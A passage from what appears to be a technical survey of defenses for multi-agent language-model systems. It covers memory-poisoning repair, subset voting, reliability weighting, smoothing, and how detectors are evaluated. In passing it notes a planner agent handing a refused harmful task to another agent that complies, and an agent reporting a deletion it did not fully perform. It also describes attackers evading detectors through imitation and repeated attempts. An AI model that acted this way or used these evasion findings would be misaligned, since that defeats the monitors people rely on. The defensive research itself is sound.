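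The repair fails when an agent copies information without recording its source. In one set of cases, agents transcribed private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed all of these cases with each of the nine methods. More generally, a summary that drops details can also destroy the links that a later repair would need to follow, according to another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026).

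Operators can fall back on broader deletions. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a multi-agent store that records each entry's author and later changes, so an operator can isolate everything that a compromised agent wrote. The recovery tool in *memorywire* removes all entries from untrusted sources and quarantines instruction-like entries from trusted ones. It can preview its changes, and by default the operator can restore what it removed. Both approaches can miss a false claim that an honest agent has restated in ordinary language.

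The operator should also check the store directly, since an agent may report a deletion that did not remove everything. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes repair, therefore ignores the agent's report and compares the store's contents before and after the repair, also checking whether legitimate entries survived. This comparison cannot cover hidden caches or copies outside the store. If the links are missing and the poisoned entry is old, the remaining option is to restore all the agents' stores from a backup made before the entry arrived, which also erases everything the team has stored since that backup.

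## Which defenses from multi-agent reinforcement learning carry over to language

SMSR's vote over random subsets of memory entries resembles a defense from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents, such as simulated robots, learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. These agents often exchange messages as they work. Some MARL defenses against false messages have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees depend on conditions that teams of language models often do not meet.

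### How the two settings differ

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which nine agents move around a field, each looking for food of its own color. Each agent can see only a short distance, so the agents share their observations. They lose points at every step while food remains.

| | MARL | Language-model teams |
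|---|---|---|
| Message | A short list of numbers, such as coordinates | Text of any length |
| Receiver | A small network trained to use such messages | Usually a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed |
| Feedback | A reward during training | Often none |
| Next message | Often a fresh observation | A reply that may repeat what the agent has read |

The last row matters most for security. In the food game, a false message can send an agent the wrong way, but the agent still reports what it sees in its next message. In a debate, an agent that accepts a false claim may pass it on.

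MARL agents also get more chances to recover from mistakes. An agent that takes a wrong step can correct it on the next, while a language-model team answering a question usually returns only one answer.

### The Ablated Message Ensemble

Sun and colleagues designed the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) so that an agent can act safely without knowing which messages are false. "Ablated" means that each decision leaves out some messages. In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages. AME assumes that an attacker can change up to $C$ of them in any way, where $C$ is less than half of $N-1$.

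1. During training, with no attacker present, the agent learns to choose actions from its own history and $k$ randomly selected messages.
2. In use, it works out an action for every possible set of $k$ messages.
3. It takes the most common action. If actions are numbers, such as accelerations, it takes the median instead.

The guarantee for the median requires more than half of the sets to contain only honest messages:

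$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

With nine messages, two of them bad, 21 of the 36 possible pairs are all-honest, so the condition holds for $k=2$. Only 35 of the 84 possible sets of three are all-honest, so it fails for $k=3$. The table shows the share of all-honest sets for other numbers of bad messages.

| Bad messages among nine | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 78% | 67% |
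| 2 | 78% | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 28% | 12% |

When the condition holds, the median lies within the range of actions that clean sets suggest. If those sets suggest speeds between 40 and 50 mph, the attacker cannot push the result above 50.

Majority votes need a different test because clean sets may disagree about the best action. With $k=2$ and two bad messages, 15 of the 36 pairs contain a bad message, so if the winning action has at least 16 votes, at least one clean pair must have voted for it. If the 21 clean pairs split 12 to 9 and the other 15 all choose the attacker's action, that action wins, but the agent can see that the guarantee does not apply because the winner has only 15 votes.

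In either case, AME guarantees only that honest messages could have led to the action, not that the action is good.

Sun and colleagues tested AME in the food game and in a simulation of ten distributors managing stocks of three products. Some attackers sent random or rearranged data, and others used reinforcement learning to find the messages that most reduced the victim's reward. AME agents that received one or two false messages earned about as much reward as they did without an attack. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

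A larger $k$ gave higher rewards when nobody attacked, because each decision used more information. With $k=2$ and two attackers, a version that used a single random pair at each step, without taking a vote, still did much better than an undefended agent. In the food game, 15 of the 28 pairs contained no attacker, so this agent had honest information slightly more than half the time and could correct its course later. A team that gives only one answer would not have that chance to correct itself.

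### Subset votes among language-model agents

The idea that AME could be applied to messages between language-model agents is an inference from these results, although Sun and colleagues do suggest using it with other untrusted sources, such as websites and questionnaires. Sharma adapted SMSR from related methods that hide random parts of an image or text.

Acting on only $k$ messages is easier for a language model than for a MARL agent. The MARL agent has to learn to do it, but a frozen language model can answer from a prompt that contains two messages instead of nine.

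The guarantee is harder to maintain when false claims spread between agents. Suppose two agents in a team of ten are compromised, and each honest agent votes over pairs of the messages it receives. If one honest agent accepts the false claim, each of the remaining honest agents receives three bad messages in the next round, and only 42% of its pairs are clean, which is less than a majority. Reading one message at a time ($k=1$) would still work with four bad messages.

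The vote can slow infection if all honest agents use it. However, each agent must also send text explaining its answer. If an agent sends a reply written from a contaminated pair, that reply may contain a false statement even though its final answer won the vote.

Free-form answers also need to be grouped by meaning before a vote. Ten honest replies may express the same answer in ten ways, while an attacker's claim tends to reappear in the same words. In a 15-case test by Sharma, the attacker won 93% of the time when only identical replies were counted together, and 13% when the same replies were grouped by meaning.

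Two defenses for systems that answer from retrieved documents handle this problem differently. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) splits the documents into separate groups and has the model answer from each. It either collects the words that appear in many answers and prompts the model with them, or combines the model's predictions for each next token. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples sets of three documents, normally from eight, and combines their embeddings. The paper's default attack poisons one of the eight, which leaves 35 of the 56 possible sets clean. With two poisoned documents, only 20 would be clean, too few for AME's median condition.

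The number of model calls is another obstacle. If ten agents each answer once for each of the 36 pairs of messages, a round takes 360 calls instead of 10. Sampling five pairs per agent reduces this to 50, but if two of the nine messages are bad, there is only a 66% chance that most of an agent's sampled pairs are free of bad messages.

Voting over five single messages would be a better choice for the same amount of compute. At most two can be bad, so any answer with at least three votes has support from at least one clean message. But an agent that reads one message at a time cannot combine the planner's plan with the researcher's facts. Subset voting therefore works best for short answers from agents with overlapping information.

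### ADMAC's reliability estimates

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, tried to avoid AME's loss of information. With their method, ADMAC, an agent reads every message but gives suspicious ones less weight. For example, an agent that has searched a location and found nothing can doubt a message that places the target there.

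The agent starts with a vector of preferences that has one number per action, based on what it has observed. Each message adds its own vector of preferences, multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1:

$$v_i = f_{\text{base}}(h_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_i(m_j)\, f_{\text{msg}}(o_i, m_j)$$

$h_i$ summarizes the agent's history, $o_i$ is its current observation, and $m_j$ is the message from agent $j$. $f_{\text{base}}$ gives the agent's own preferences, and $f_{\text{msg}}$ gives preferences based on a message. The softmax converts the totals into probabilities.

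Suppose an agent's own observations favor turning left by 1 point. An honest message adds 1 point for left, and a false one adds 3 for right. If the agent gives both messages full weight, it turns left with 27% probability. Reducing the false message's weight to 0.1 raises that probability to 85%.

A separate network estimates the weights. To train it, Yu, Qiu and colleagues replaced some messages with random or adversarial ones, then labeled a message reliable if it still favored the action the agent would most likely have taken without interference. The labels therefore describe whether a message is useful, so an honest but misleading message can be labeled unreliable.

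In three cooperative games with five agents, ADMAC had the best overall results against four attacks that were not in its training data. AME resisted attacks to some degree but performed poorly even when there was no attack, because following the consensus kept agents from using information that only one of them had. The comparison under attack put AME at a disadvantage, because it can tolerate only one bad message among the four that each agent receives. If attackers altered 30% of messages at random, an agent would receive two or more bad ones 35% of the time.

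A language model reads all the messages in one prompt and combines them internally, so a defender cannot control each message's influence as directly as in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The defender can delete a message or state its score in the prompt, but the model may not reduce the message's influence in proportion to the score. The defender could restore separate weights by having the model answer once per message and then taking a weighted vote, but the model could then no longer combine facts from several messages.

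Estimating reliability is easier to carry over. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists a reliability estimator with ADMAC's design among its defenses for agent communication. A-Trust, which scores messages before delivery, is a close counterpart, though this comparison is an inference. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) use the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens to decide which messages to remove or give less weight. This made teams more robust across several models and communication graphs, but the signal became less useful in later rounds, so they recommend acting early.

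Yu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator performs poorly when messages carry unique information. This is a serious limitation for teams of specialists. For example, a refund agent that has never seen the company's policy has nothing to check a false rule against.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a decision less sensitive to small changes in its input by repeating it with random noise added to that input. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

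The ten agents formed a ring, and each held a number between 0 and 1. To try to agree on one number, each agent repeatedly read its neighbors' numbers and chose a new one. The defense added noise to the numbers in an agent's input, asked the model several times, and averaged the answers after removing the most extreme ones. It did this both to check a neighbor's number and to choose the agent's own. If the first few answers varied widely, it queried the model more times.

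The guarantee divides the possible outputs into regions. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy query gives an output in the most likely region, and $p_B$ the probability for the next most likely. The most likely region stays the same if the total change $\delta$ to the input satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Psi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the limit is 0.128. The guarantee would cover a neighbor that reports 0.3 instead of 0.2, but not one that reports 0.9.

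In the simulation, malicious agents shifted the normal agents' final numbers by an average of 0.125 from where they would otherwise have ended. The defense reduced this to 0.013. Hu and colleagues also simulated ten drones that had to fly in formation while some reported false positions. With the defense, the drones stayed close to the formation they flew without attackers, but the paper gives no measurements for this test.

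The guarantee applies to the most likely region, but the agents act on a trimmed average, which may fall in another region. Hu and colleagues also argue that repeated queries expose liars because false reports must stay consistent, but an attacker can easily send the same false number every time.

The guarantee does not cover free text. Noise and distance are easy to define for numbers, but no comparable measure captures how far a sentence's meaning has changed. A defender could hide random words instead, but a guarantee would then hold only if the attacker controlled a limited number of words, and a compromised agent controls every word of its message. Leaving out whole messages, as AME does, therefore makes more sense.

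### Trimming extreme values

Trimming comes from distributed computing and control theory rather than MARL, but it also assumes numerical messages. Anand and Pappas applied it to language models by filtering the numbers that agents proposed. The classical theorem assumes that each agent combines the remaining numbers by a fixed rule. A language model can ignore the rule and write any number, so the guarantee does not carry over automatically. The filter worked well in the complete graph but added little in another densely connected graph, where agents already agreed most of the time.

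The benefit of trimming also depends on the attacker. In a similar number game, Ju and colleagues found that trimming raised the rate of agreement from 30% to 66% when the attacker chose numbers at random, but only from 14% to 23% when the attacker was trained to prevent agreement.

Lee and colleagues present Self-Anchored Consensus as an adaptation of the classical filter for agents that exchange text. It drops low-scoring answers instead of extreme numbers. For debates, Ju and colleagues hid from each agent the dissenting answer with the least support among the replies it received. This recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the trained attacker, but it would also hide a correct answer that only one agent gave.

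### Reconstructing messages

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes another MARL method, a 2022 system called R-MACRL, which uses one network to detect altered messages and another to try to reconstruct the originals. Sun and colleagues note that it handles only one false message and needs the true messages for training.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues make the more basic objection that a useful message contains information the receiver lacks, so the receiver usually cannot work out the original message from what it already knows.

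The nearest language counterpart is STAR (Luo and colleagues), which uses a verifier model to correct false sentences. The comparison is an inference, because STAR replaces a false claim with the verifier's own version, whether or not the sender would have written it. A language model can often correct a false statement about physics using general facts learned in training, but it cannot recover a customer's order number that an attacker has changed unless the number also appears elsewhere.

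### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes agents to attacks while they learn. In some MARL work, the attacker may change a message $m$ to $\hat{m}$ only within a norm bound:

$$\|\hat{m} - m\| \le \varepsilon$$

For a pair of coordinates, a small $\varepsilon$ means a small error in position. In text, the size of a change doesn't determine how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to "refund approved" reverses the meaning, while a full paraphrase may preserve it.

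Even in MARL, the evidence for adversarial training is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that it did no better than ordinary training when attackers could change several messages in any way. Yu, Qiu and colleagues found it fairly reliable, though it performed slightly worse when there was no attack. Neither study limited the size of the changes, so the different results may come from the games or from how the attackers chose their messages.

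Researchers have applied adversarial training to language models without the norm bound. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models in teams of three. The attackers were first trained on about 4,000 examples of how to write attack prompts. Attackers and defenders then improved together, with attackers rewarded for making the team produce harmful output and defenders for staying safe and completing their tasks.

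In tests with altered role prompts, corrupted messages and hijacked user instructions, the attack success rate stayed below 20% for the trained teams. It reached 38% for the comparison teams, some of which had an inspector or checked their own inputs. Training lowered task accuracy only slightly, and in some cases raised it.

Ju and colleagues used a simpler procedure to defend against persuasion. They collected debates that included their trained attacker and sampled several replies from the honest model at each turn. If a reply matched the answer the same agent had given at that point in a debate without the attacker, they labeled it consistent. They then fine-tuned the model on about 5,700 pairs of replies to prefer the consistent one. ADMAC's labels are similarly based on what the agent would have done without interference.

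Without an attack, the trained agents scored 71%, compared with 69% before training, so they still seemed able to benefit from discussion. When attacked by another research group's persuader, which was not used in training, they scored 68%, compared with 43% for untrained agents. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain their attacker against the improved agents. Both methods also require access to the model's parameters, so an operator who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use them.

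### Comparing the transfers

The table marks a link between two methods as an inference unless it comes from researchers who worked on one of the methods or reviewed them.

| Defense | Main assumption | Language counterpart | Evidence with language models | Source of the link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset voting (AME) | Fewer than half of the messages are bad, and honest ones overlap | Answer from small sets of messages, group the answers, then vote | SMSR resisted one poisoned memory entry; evidence on agents' messages is indirect | Inference | Promising for short answers in early rounds |
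| Trimming | The number of bad neighbors has a known limit | Remove extreme numbers, low scores or answers with little support | Strong in a simple number game, partial in debates | Researchers | Works for numbers, less reliable for text |
| Reliability weights (ADMAC) | The receiver can check messages against its own information | Score messages, then filter them or reduce their weight | A-Trust and confidence scores reduced harm | Survey for ADMAC; inference for A-Trust | Scoring carries over, precise weighting does not |
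| Reconstruction | Other information reveals the true message | Correct false sentences, as STAR does | Corrections raised accuracy under attack | Inference | Useful for facts that a verifier can check |
| Adversarial training within a norm bound | Attacks change messages only slightly | Train on attacks written in ordinary text | Two methods reduced harm in teams of small models | Researchers for the training; inference for the contrast with norm bounds | The training carries over, the bound does not |
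| Randomized smoothing | The total change to the input stays below a limit | Add noise to numbers in prompts | One number game and one drone simulation | Researchers | Works for small numerical changes only |

### When language models exchange numbers

Some newer teams of language models send each other internal vectors instead of text. One setup in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) connects a Llama model to a Qwen model through a trained network with 27.3 million parameters, far fewer than either model has. Both language models stay frozen, and each step transfers up to 80 vectors.

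Communication through vectors is closer to MARL, because the messages are numerical and part of the receiving side is trainable. A designer could train the connecting network on random subsets of messages, as in AME, or on messages with limited noise. Applying these defenses here is an inference from MARL, and a small distance between vectors does not guarantee a small difference in what the receiving model does.

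The problem of unique information also remains when agents send numerical messages. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) examines teams that share the internal data a model stores while reading text. Each agent holds different private evidence, and some are malicious. In such a team, a vote over subsets could discard the only honest message that contains a necessary fact, just as it could in a team that communicates in words.

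## How the defenses are tested and what the tests leave out

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, XG-Guard, INFA-Guard and SAIGuard were all evaluated with nearly the same test, so their results are easier to compare, but their evaluations also leave out the same conditions.

### The common test

In these tests, a team of about eight agents, connected in a chain, tree, star or random graph, answers questions. Usually three of them are attackers throughout. After three rounds of messages, the researchers count the agents whose output is wrong or harmful. For prompt attacks, the questions come from CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K. InjecAgent supplies hostile instructions hidden in tool outputs, and PoisonRAG supplies false passages for the agents' memories.

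Most of these questions have known answers, so they are easy to score. But a single agent can usually answer them, so when a defense isolates an honest member, the team loses less than a team of specialists would.

The samples are also small. In *BlindGuard*, the accuracies on clean questions are all multiples of 1/60, and most attack success rates are multiples of 1/300. These figures are consistent with 60 questions per test and five honest agents per team, so one question changes the team's accuracy by 1.7 points.

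### A known number of attackers

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard with exactly three compromised agents every time, and it flagged the three agents with the highest scores. The tests therefore don't show whether it can detect that an attack is under way. On a clean team, the same rule would isolate three honest agents.

They fixed the number because some competing detectors gave nearly every agent a high score and, with an ordinary cutoff, would have stopped all communication. But the rule ties two kinds of error together, since every missed attacker means that an honest agent is flagged instead. The published AUCs also seem to come from these three flags rather than from the full ranking of agents. They match the values that 60 teams of eight could produce under

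$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2}$$

On this reading, an AUC of 80% means that BlindGuard missed 25% of the attackers and flagged 15% of the honest agents.

Two further tests changed BlindGuard's rule for flagging agents. When it could flag only two, the share of wrong agents rose from 19% to 27% in the chain and from 27% to 34% in the random graph (the undefended rates match those for MMLU). In the other test, BlindGuard flagged every agent that scored above a cutoff. On CSQA, this made little difference in the chain and the tree, but in the star the share of wrong agents rose from 22% to 27% under prompt injection and from 9% to 16% under memory attacks. Miao and colleagues do not report how many honest agents the cutoff flagged.

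### When attacks are rare

In the common test, three of eight agents are bad in every run, though an operator would hope for far fewer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The table compares 100 runs under test conditions with 100 runs that contain one bad agent in total.

| | Three bad agents in every run | One bad agent in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad agents | 300 | 1 |
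| Honest agents | 500 | 799 |
| Expected correct flags | 270 | 0.9 |
| Expected false flags | 25 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 92% | 2% |

The detector is equally good in both columns and would have the same AUC. But in the second column, an operator who isolated every flagged agent would remove about 40 honest agents for each attacker. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.11%. A rule that always flags three agents would produce 300 flags, of which at most one would be correct.

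Measured false alarm rates are often well above 5%. In Xu and colleagues' tests on teams that worked in rounds, G-Safeguard's rate was 20% to 26% and BlindGuard's was 30% to 35%.

Ordinary mistakes are much more common than attacks should be. In the set that Ma and colleagues used to compare detectors, 19.7% of the agents' actions were wrong even though there was no attacker. At that error rate, about 82% of the example detector's flags would be correct. A detector that works well for catching ordinary mistakes may therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful for security.

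### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose three attackers in a team of eight argue for answer D. Three honest agents end with B and two end with D, one of which had already chosen D before reading any messages. This one run gives at least five different success rates:

| What the researchers count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All agents that end with D | 62.5% |
| Honest agents that end with D | 40% |
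| Honest agents that switched to D | 20% |
| Runs in which D wins the vote | 100% |
| Runs in which D wins among the honest agents | 0% |

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation works and found that 13 calculated an attack success rate, but that these works used different units and definitions of success. They recommend naming the unit, such as "per-agent" or "per-run", and stating exactly which event counts as a success.

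Some measures also count harm that no attacker caused. GAMMAF, a test suite that places hostile agents in simulated debates, has one such success measure, according to *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures.

The final result of a test also does not show where the team failed. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) describes two teams, built with different frameworks, that carried out the same harmful request. In the first team, the planner recognized the danger but passed on only a small step, so the agent that performed it could not see its purpose. In the second, the planner did not recognize the danger, and when one agent refused the task, the planner gave it to another, which complied. The attack success rate is the same for both, but the first team needs a planner that can stop the work, and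 the second needs a rule that one agent's refusal is final.

A test that looks only at final answers would miss failures that don't affect the result. In the puzzles used by Ma and colleagues, 8% to 30% of failures, depending on the model, happened in puzzles the team still solved.

### An audit of 44 evaluations

The audit by Yang and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, so it leaves out most papers that introduce a defense. Of the 44, 42 tested an attack or failure, and the other two measured privacy without an attacker. Only 16 of the 42 also tested a defense.

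Team membership was fixed in 42 works. In the other two, agents could start new agents, but a single administrator controlled the system. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how a team should admit an unknown agent, change its trust in that agent or revoke its access. This gap matters most for reputation systems and for filters that assume a limit on the number of bad agents, since an attacker who can add agents may exceed the limit.

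Basic details were often missing too. Thirty-eight works reported the communication graph and 32 reported the models, but only 18 gave an exact number of agents. Without that number, a reader cannot tell what fraction of the team was hostile.

Few evaluations showed that working in a team made the attack worse. In 21 works, a single agent could have faced the same attack, but only six compared the team with a single agent. Other failures, such as secret cooperation, require several agents. For these, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the team and changing only the relationship under study, for instance by removing a communication link. Twelve of 36 works made this kind of comparison.

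Tests need a single-agent comparison to show whether working in a team makes agents more or less vulnerable. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) tested obvious injected commands on single agents and on debates among three agents. The attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often in debates as on single agents with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.76 times as often with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so debating gave some protection in that case.

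### What a defense claims to do

Yang and colleagues propose describing every defense in five parts. The last column of the table applies their scheme to BlindGuard.

| Part | Question | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Path target | Which harm does it stop, and on which route? | False or harmful content spreading through messages |
| Observation | What can it see? | The agents' replies and the communication graph |
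| Intervention | What can it change, and when? | It cuts links after a reply and before the next round |
| Trust boundary | What must remain secure or honest? | The detector, the message records, the clean training runs and most of the agents |
| Recovery | What can it repair after a failure? | Nothing that an agent has already accepted or stored |

This description makes gaps easier to find. If the agents also share a memory, for example, an attack can still spread through it after a link is cut. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step of an attack does not protect the system if another route leads to the same harm.

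### Attackers that adapt

In many tests, the attackers follow a fixed prompt and know nothing about the defense. Zhang and colleagues argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that stopping most attacks from such obvious attackers does not show that a defense is robust, because the detector may only have learned to recognize their style. Pai found that detectors tuned to obvious commands often miss injections written in a field's professional language.

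Miao and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade BlindGuard. They gave the attackers the correct answer and told them to argue for a wrong one while imitating the correct reasoning, so that their messages would resemble honest ones. BlindGuard's AUC averaged 79% over the four graphs, the same as for the ordinary attack.

This narrow test used one prompt written in advance, one model and one set of questions. The attackers never learned whether BlindGuard had flagged them, so they could not improve. Miao and colleagues also do not report whether the hostile messages became more similar to honest ones.

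In another test, one attacker added irrelevant text to draw attention away from its allies. Without a defense, this did less harm than the ordinary attack. In the star-shaped network, 36% of agents ended up with wrong answers, compared with 50%. BlindGuard reduced the 36% to 17%, but this test was not demanding because the attack was already weaker.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much attackers gain from trying again. In each contest, an attacker model tried to make a defender model break a rule, for example by revealing a secret. The attacker saw the reply and the result after every attempt, but the defender had no memory of earlier attempts. The table shows the share of the 945 contests, 315 per defender, in which the attack succeeded.

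| Defender | First attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt. Newer models have since replaced all three defenders, but the comparison shows how much testing with a single attempt can underestimate the risk.

The attackers benefited from learning as well as from repetition. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none of 36.

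Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but only 12% against a different one. A fixed collection of attacks found on one model can therefore make another model look safer than it is. The choice of attacker also affects the results. Three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though they used three times as many contests.

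The contests involved single defenders, so the percentages do not apply to teams. Agents in a team usually remember earlier rounds, which could help them. In one comparison, giving the defender a memory lowered attack success from 57% to 31%. But an attacker can try several agents in a team, and any agent it persuades may help persuade the rest. No result here shows which effect is larger.

### Why one detector gets different scores

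Published AUCs for G-Safeguard on CSQA with planted attackers range from 33% to 100%, depending partly on how closely its training data matched the test.

Researchers test defenses by changing the model, the attack and the way the team works. In Xu and colleagues' tests, G-Safeguard scored much lower when the agents no longer worked in rounds. Ma and colleagues found that each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.4 chose the right next puzzle 66% of the time and read its clues correctly 98% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 always chose the right puzzle but read its clues correctly only 46% of the time. A detector tuned to one model's mistakes may therefore miss another's.

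Two studies of the same defense may test different software. *CatchBench* tests simplified versions of G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, another graph-based detector, adapted to its own tasks. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS from its published description. Researchers who propose a new detector usually run the older ones themselves, and they have less reason to tune those carefully than to tune their own.

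An average can hide large differences between runs. Xu and colleagues varied the share of compromised agents from zero to 40% and averaged the results. On CSQA, G-Safeguard's false alarm rate averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Since the rate cannot be negative, it was probably low in most runs and very high in a few, and an operator would want to know what happened in those few.

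Some scores suggest that a detector's assumptions don't fit the test. TAM, the general-purpose graph detector, had an AUC of 45% to 57% in Miao and colleagues' CSQA test, close to guessing. In Xu and colleagues' test without rounds, its AUC was 18%. Reversing its ranking would have given 82%, so it did detect a difference between honest and compromised agents but usually ranked the honest ones as more suspicious.

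Comparisons between detectors are therefore most reliable within one test, where all the detectors check the same messages. Even then, the ranking may change if the model or attack changes.

### The cost on clean tasks

A defense can make a team worse even when nobody is attacking it. Peigné and colleagues call this problem a "multi-agent security tax" in the title of a 2025 paper on the trade-off between security and collaboration. According to Arora and colleagues, the paper proposes two defenses against hostile instructions that spread from agent to agent. One gives the agents safety instructions, and the other puts examples of safe responses to malicious inputs in their memories. Both could make agents suspicious of legitimate requests from their teammates.

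Many defense papers report accuracy only under attack, but Miao and colleagues also tested BlindGuard without one. On CSQA, accuracy was 90% without the defense and 88% to 90% with it. In the setting used for memory attacks, accuracy stayed at 100%. BlindGuard increased the time for three rounds from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes. If it flagged three of the eight agents in every attack-free run, as in the main test, these results mainly show that five agents can answer such questions about as well as eight.

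Isolating flagged agents does more damage when agents depend on one another, which tests with interchangeable agents can miss. Xu and colleagues had five specialist agents answer HotPotQA questions that require combining facts from several documents. One agent searched for documents and another selected the evidence. Under attack, teams produced a final answer 68% of the time with G-Safeguard and 66% with BlindGuard, which both isolate flagged agents, and 96% with AcMAS, which adjusts their activations instead. These rates count any final output, even a wrong one. The test included attackers, so the rates also don't measure how much isolation harms a team when there are none.

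A test also needs a limit on how much a defense may lower performance. Kachuee and colleagues accept a guard if its score on clean tasks is no lower than the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded system. This rule is more lenient when the sample is small. If an unguarded team gets 54 of 60 tasks right (90%), the interval starts just below 80%, so a guard that lowers the score by ten points would still pass. With 1,000 tasks at the same success rate, the limit would be 88%. A fixed limit of, say, two points would be stricter, provided the test included enough tasks to measure a drop that small.

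### Newer test suites

Several newer suites cover more than question answering. TAMAS and ACIArena, both used to test MAS-Guard, include attacks on teams that use different frameworks and communication graphs. ACIArena also has standard interfaces for adding new systems, attacks and defenses. AgentLeak checks whether private information leaks through messages between agents, even if the final answer looks safe.

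SafeAgents, a test suite by Arora and colleagues, tests five team designs on four sets of harmful or manipulated tasks, including web use, tool use and code. It records whether the planner or another agent refused, and whether the rest of the team ignored the refusal. Most of the attacks come from the user's request, so the suite is a weaker test of defenses against a hostile team member.

MAADBench, the suite by Ma and colleagues, addresses the problem of tests going out of date. Its small tasks can form about $10^{37}$ puzzles, so researchers can give each new model puzzles it is unlikely to have seen in training. But they would have to add attackers to test a security defense with it.

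Researchers can't easily combine these suites because their formats for tasks, attacks and records differ. Yang and colleagues note that moving a component from one suite to another would require extra software to translate between the formats. Using more suites would also still leave the defenses untested on teams whose membership changes.

### A minimum protocol

A researcher could fill most of these gaps with eight additions to the common test:

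1. **State the claim.** Describe the defense in Yang and colleagues' five parts. Give the exact number of agents and attackers, the model, the communication graph and the number of rounds.
2. **Use the right comparisons.** Run the same tasks with a single agent, a vote without communication, an undefended team and the defended team. For a defense that removes agents or links, add a version that removes the same number at random.
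3. **Hide the number of attackers.** Include runs with zero, one, two and three attackers, and do not tell the defense which is which. Choose its cutoff on separate runs.
4. **Measure false alarms on clean teams.** Report how many honest agents the defense flags per 100 clean runs. To support a false alarm rate below about 0.11%, a team of eight needs at least 340 clean runs with no false flag, assuming one independent check per agent.
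5. **Report two success rates.** Count the honest agents that switch to the attacker's answer, and separately the runs that end in a wrong answer or harmful action. Give the totals behind both percentages.
6. **Change the conditions.** Include an attack and a model that the defense did not see in training, and a team in which each agent holds information the others need. Report each result separately as well as the average.
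7. **Let the attacker learn.** Give at least two attacker models a description of the defense and 15 attempts, with feedback after each one. Report success after the first, fifth and fifteenth attempts, and search for new attacks against each defense.
8. **Check the cost and the aftermath.** Set the acceptable loss on clean tasks before testing, and report the added time and tokens. After the defense has removed an attacker, continue for several rounds, add a new agent and start a fresh session with the same memory to see whether the harm returns.
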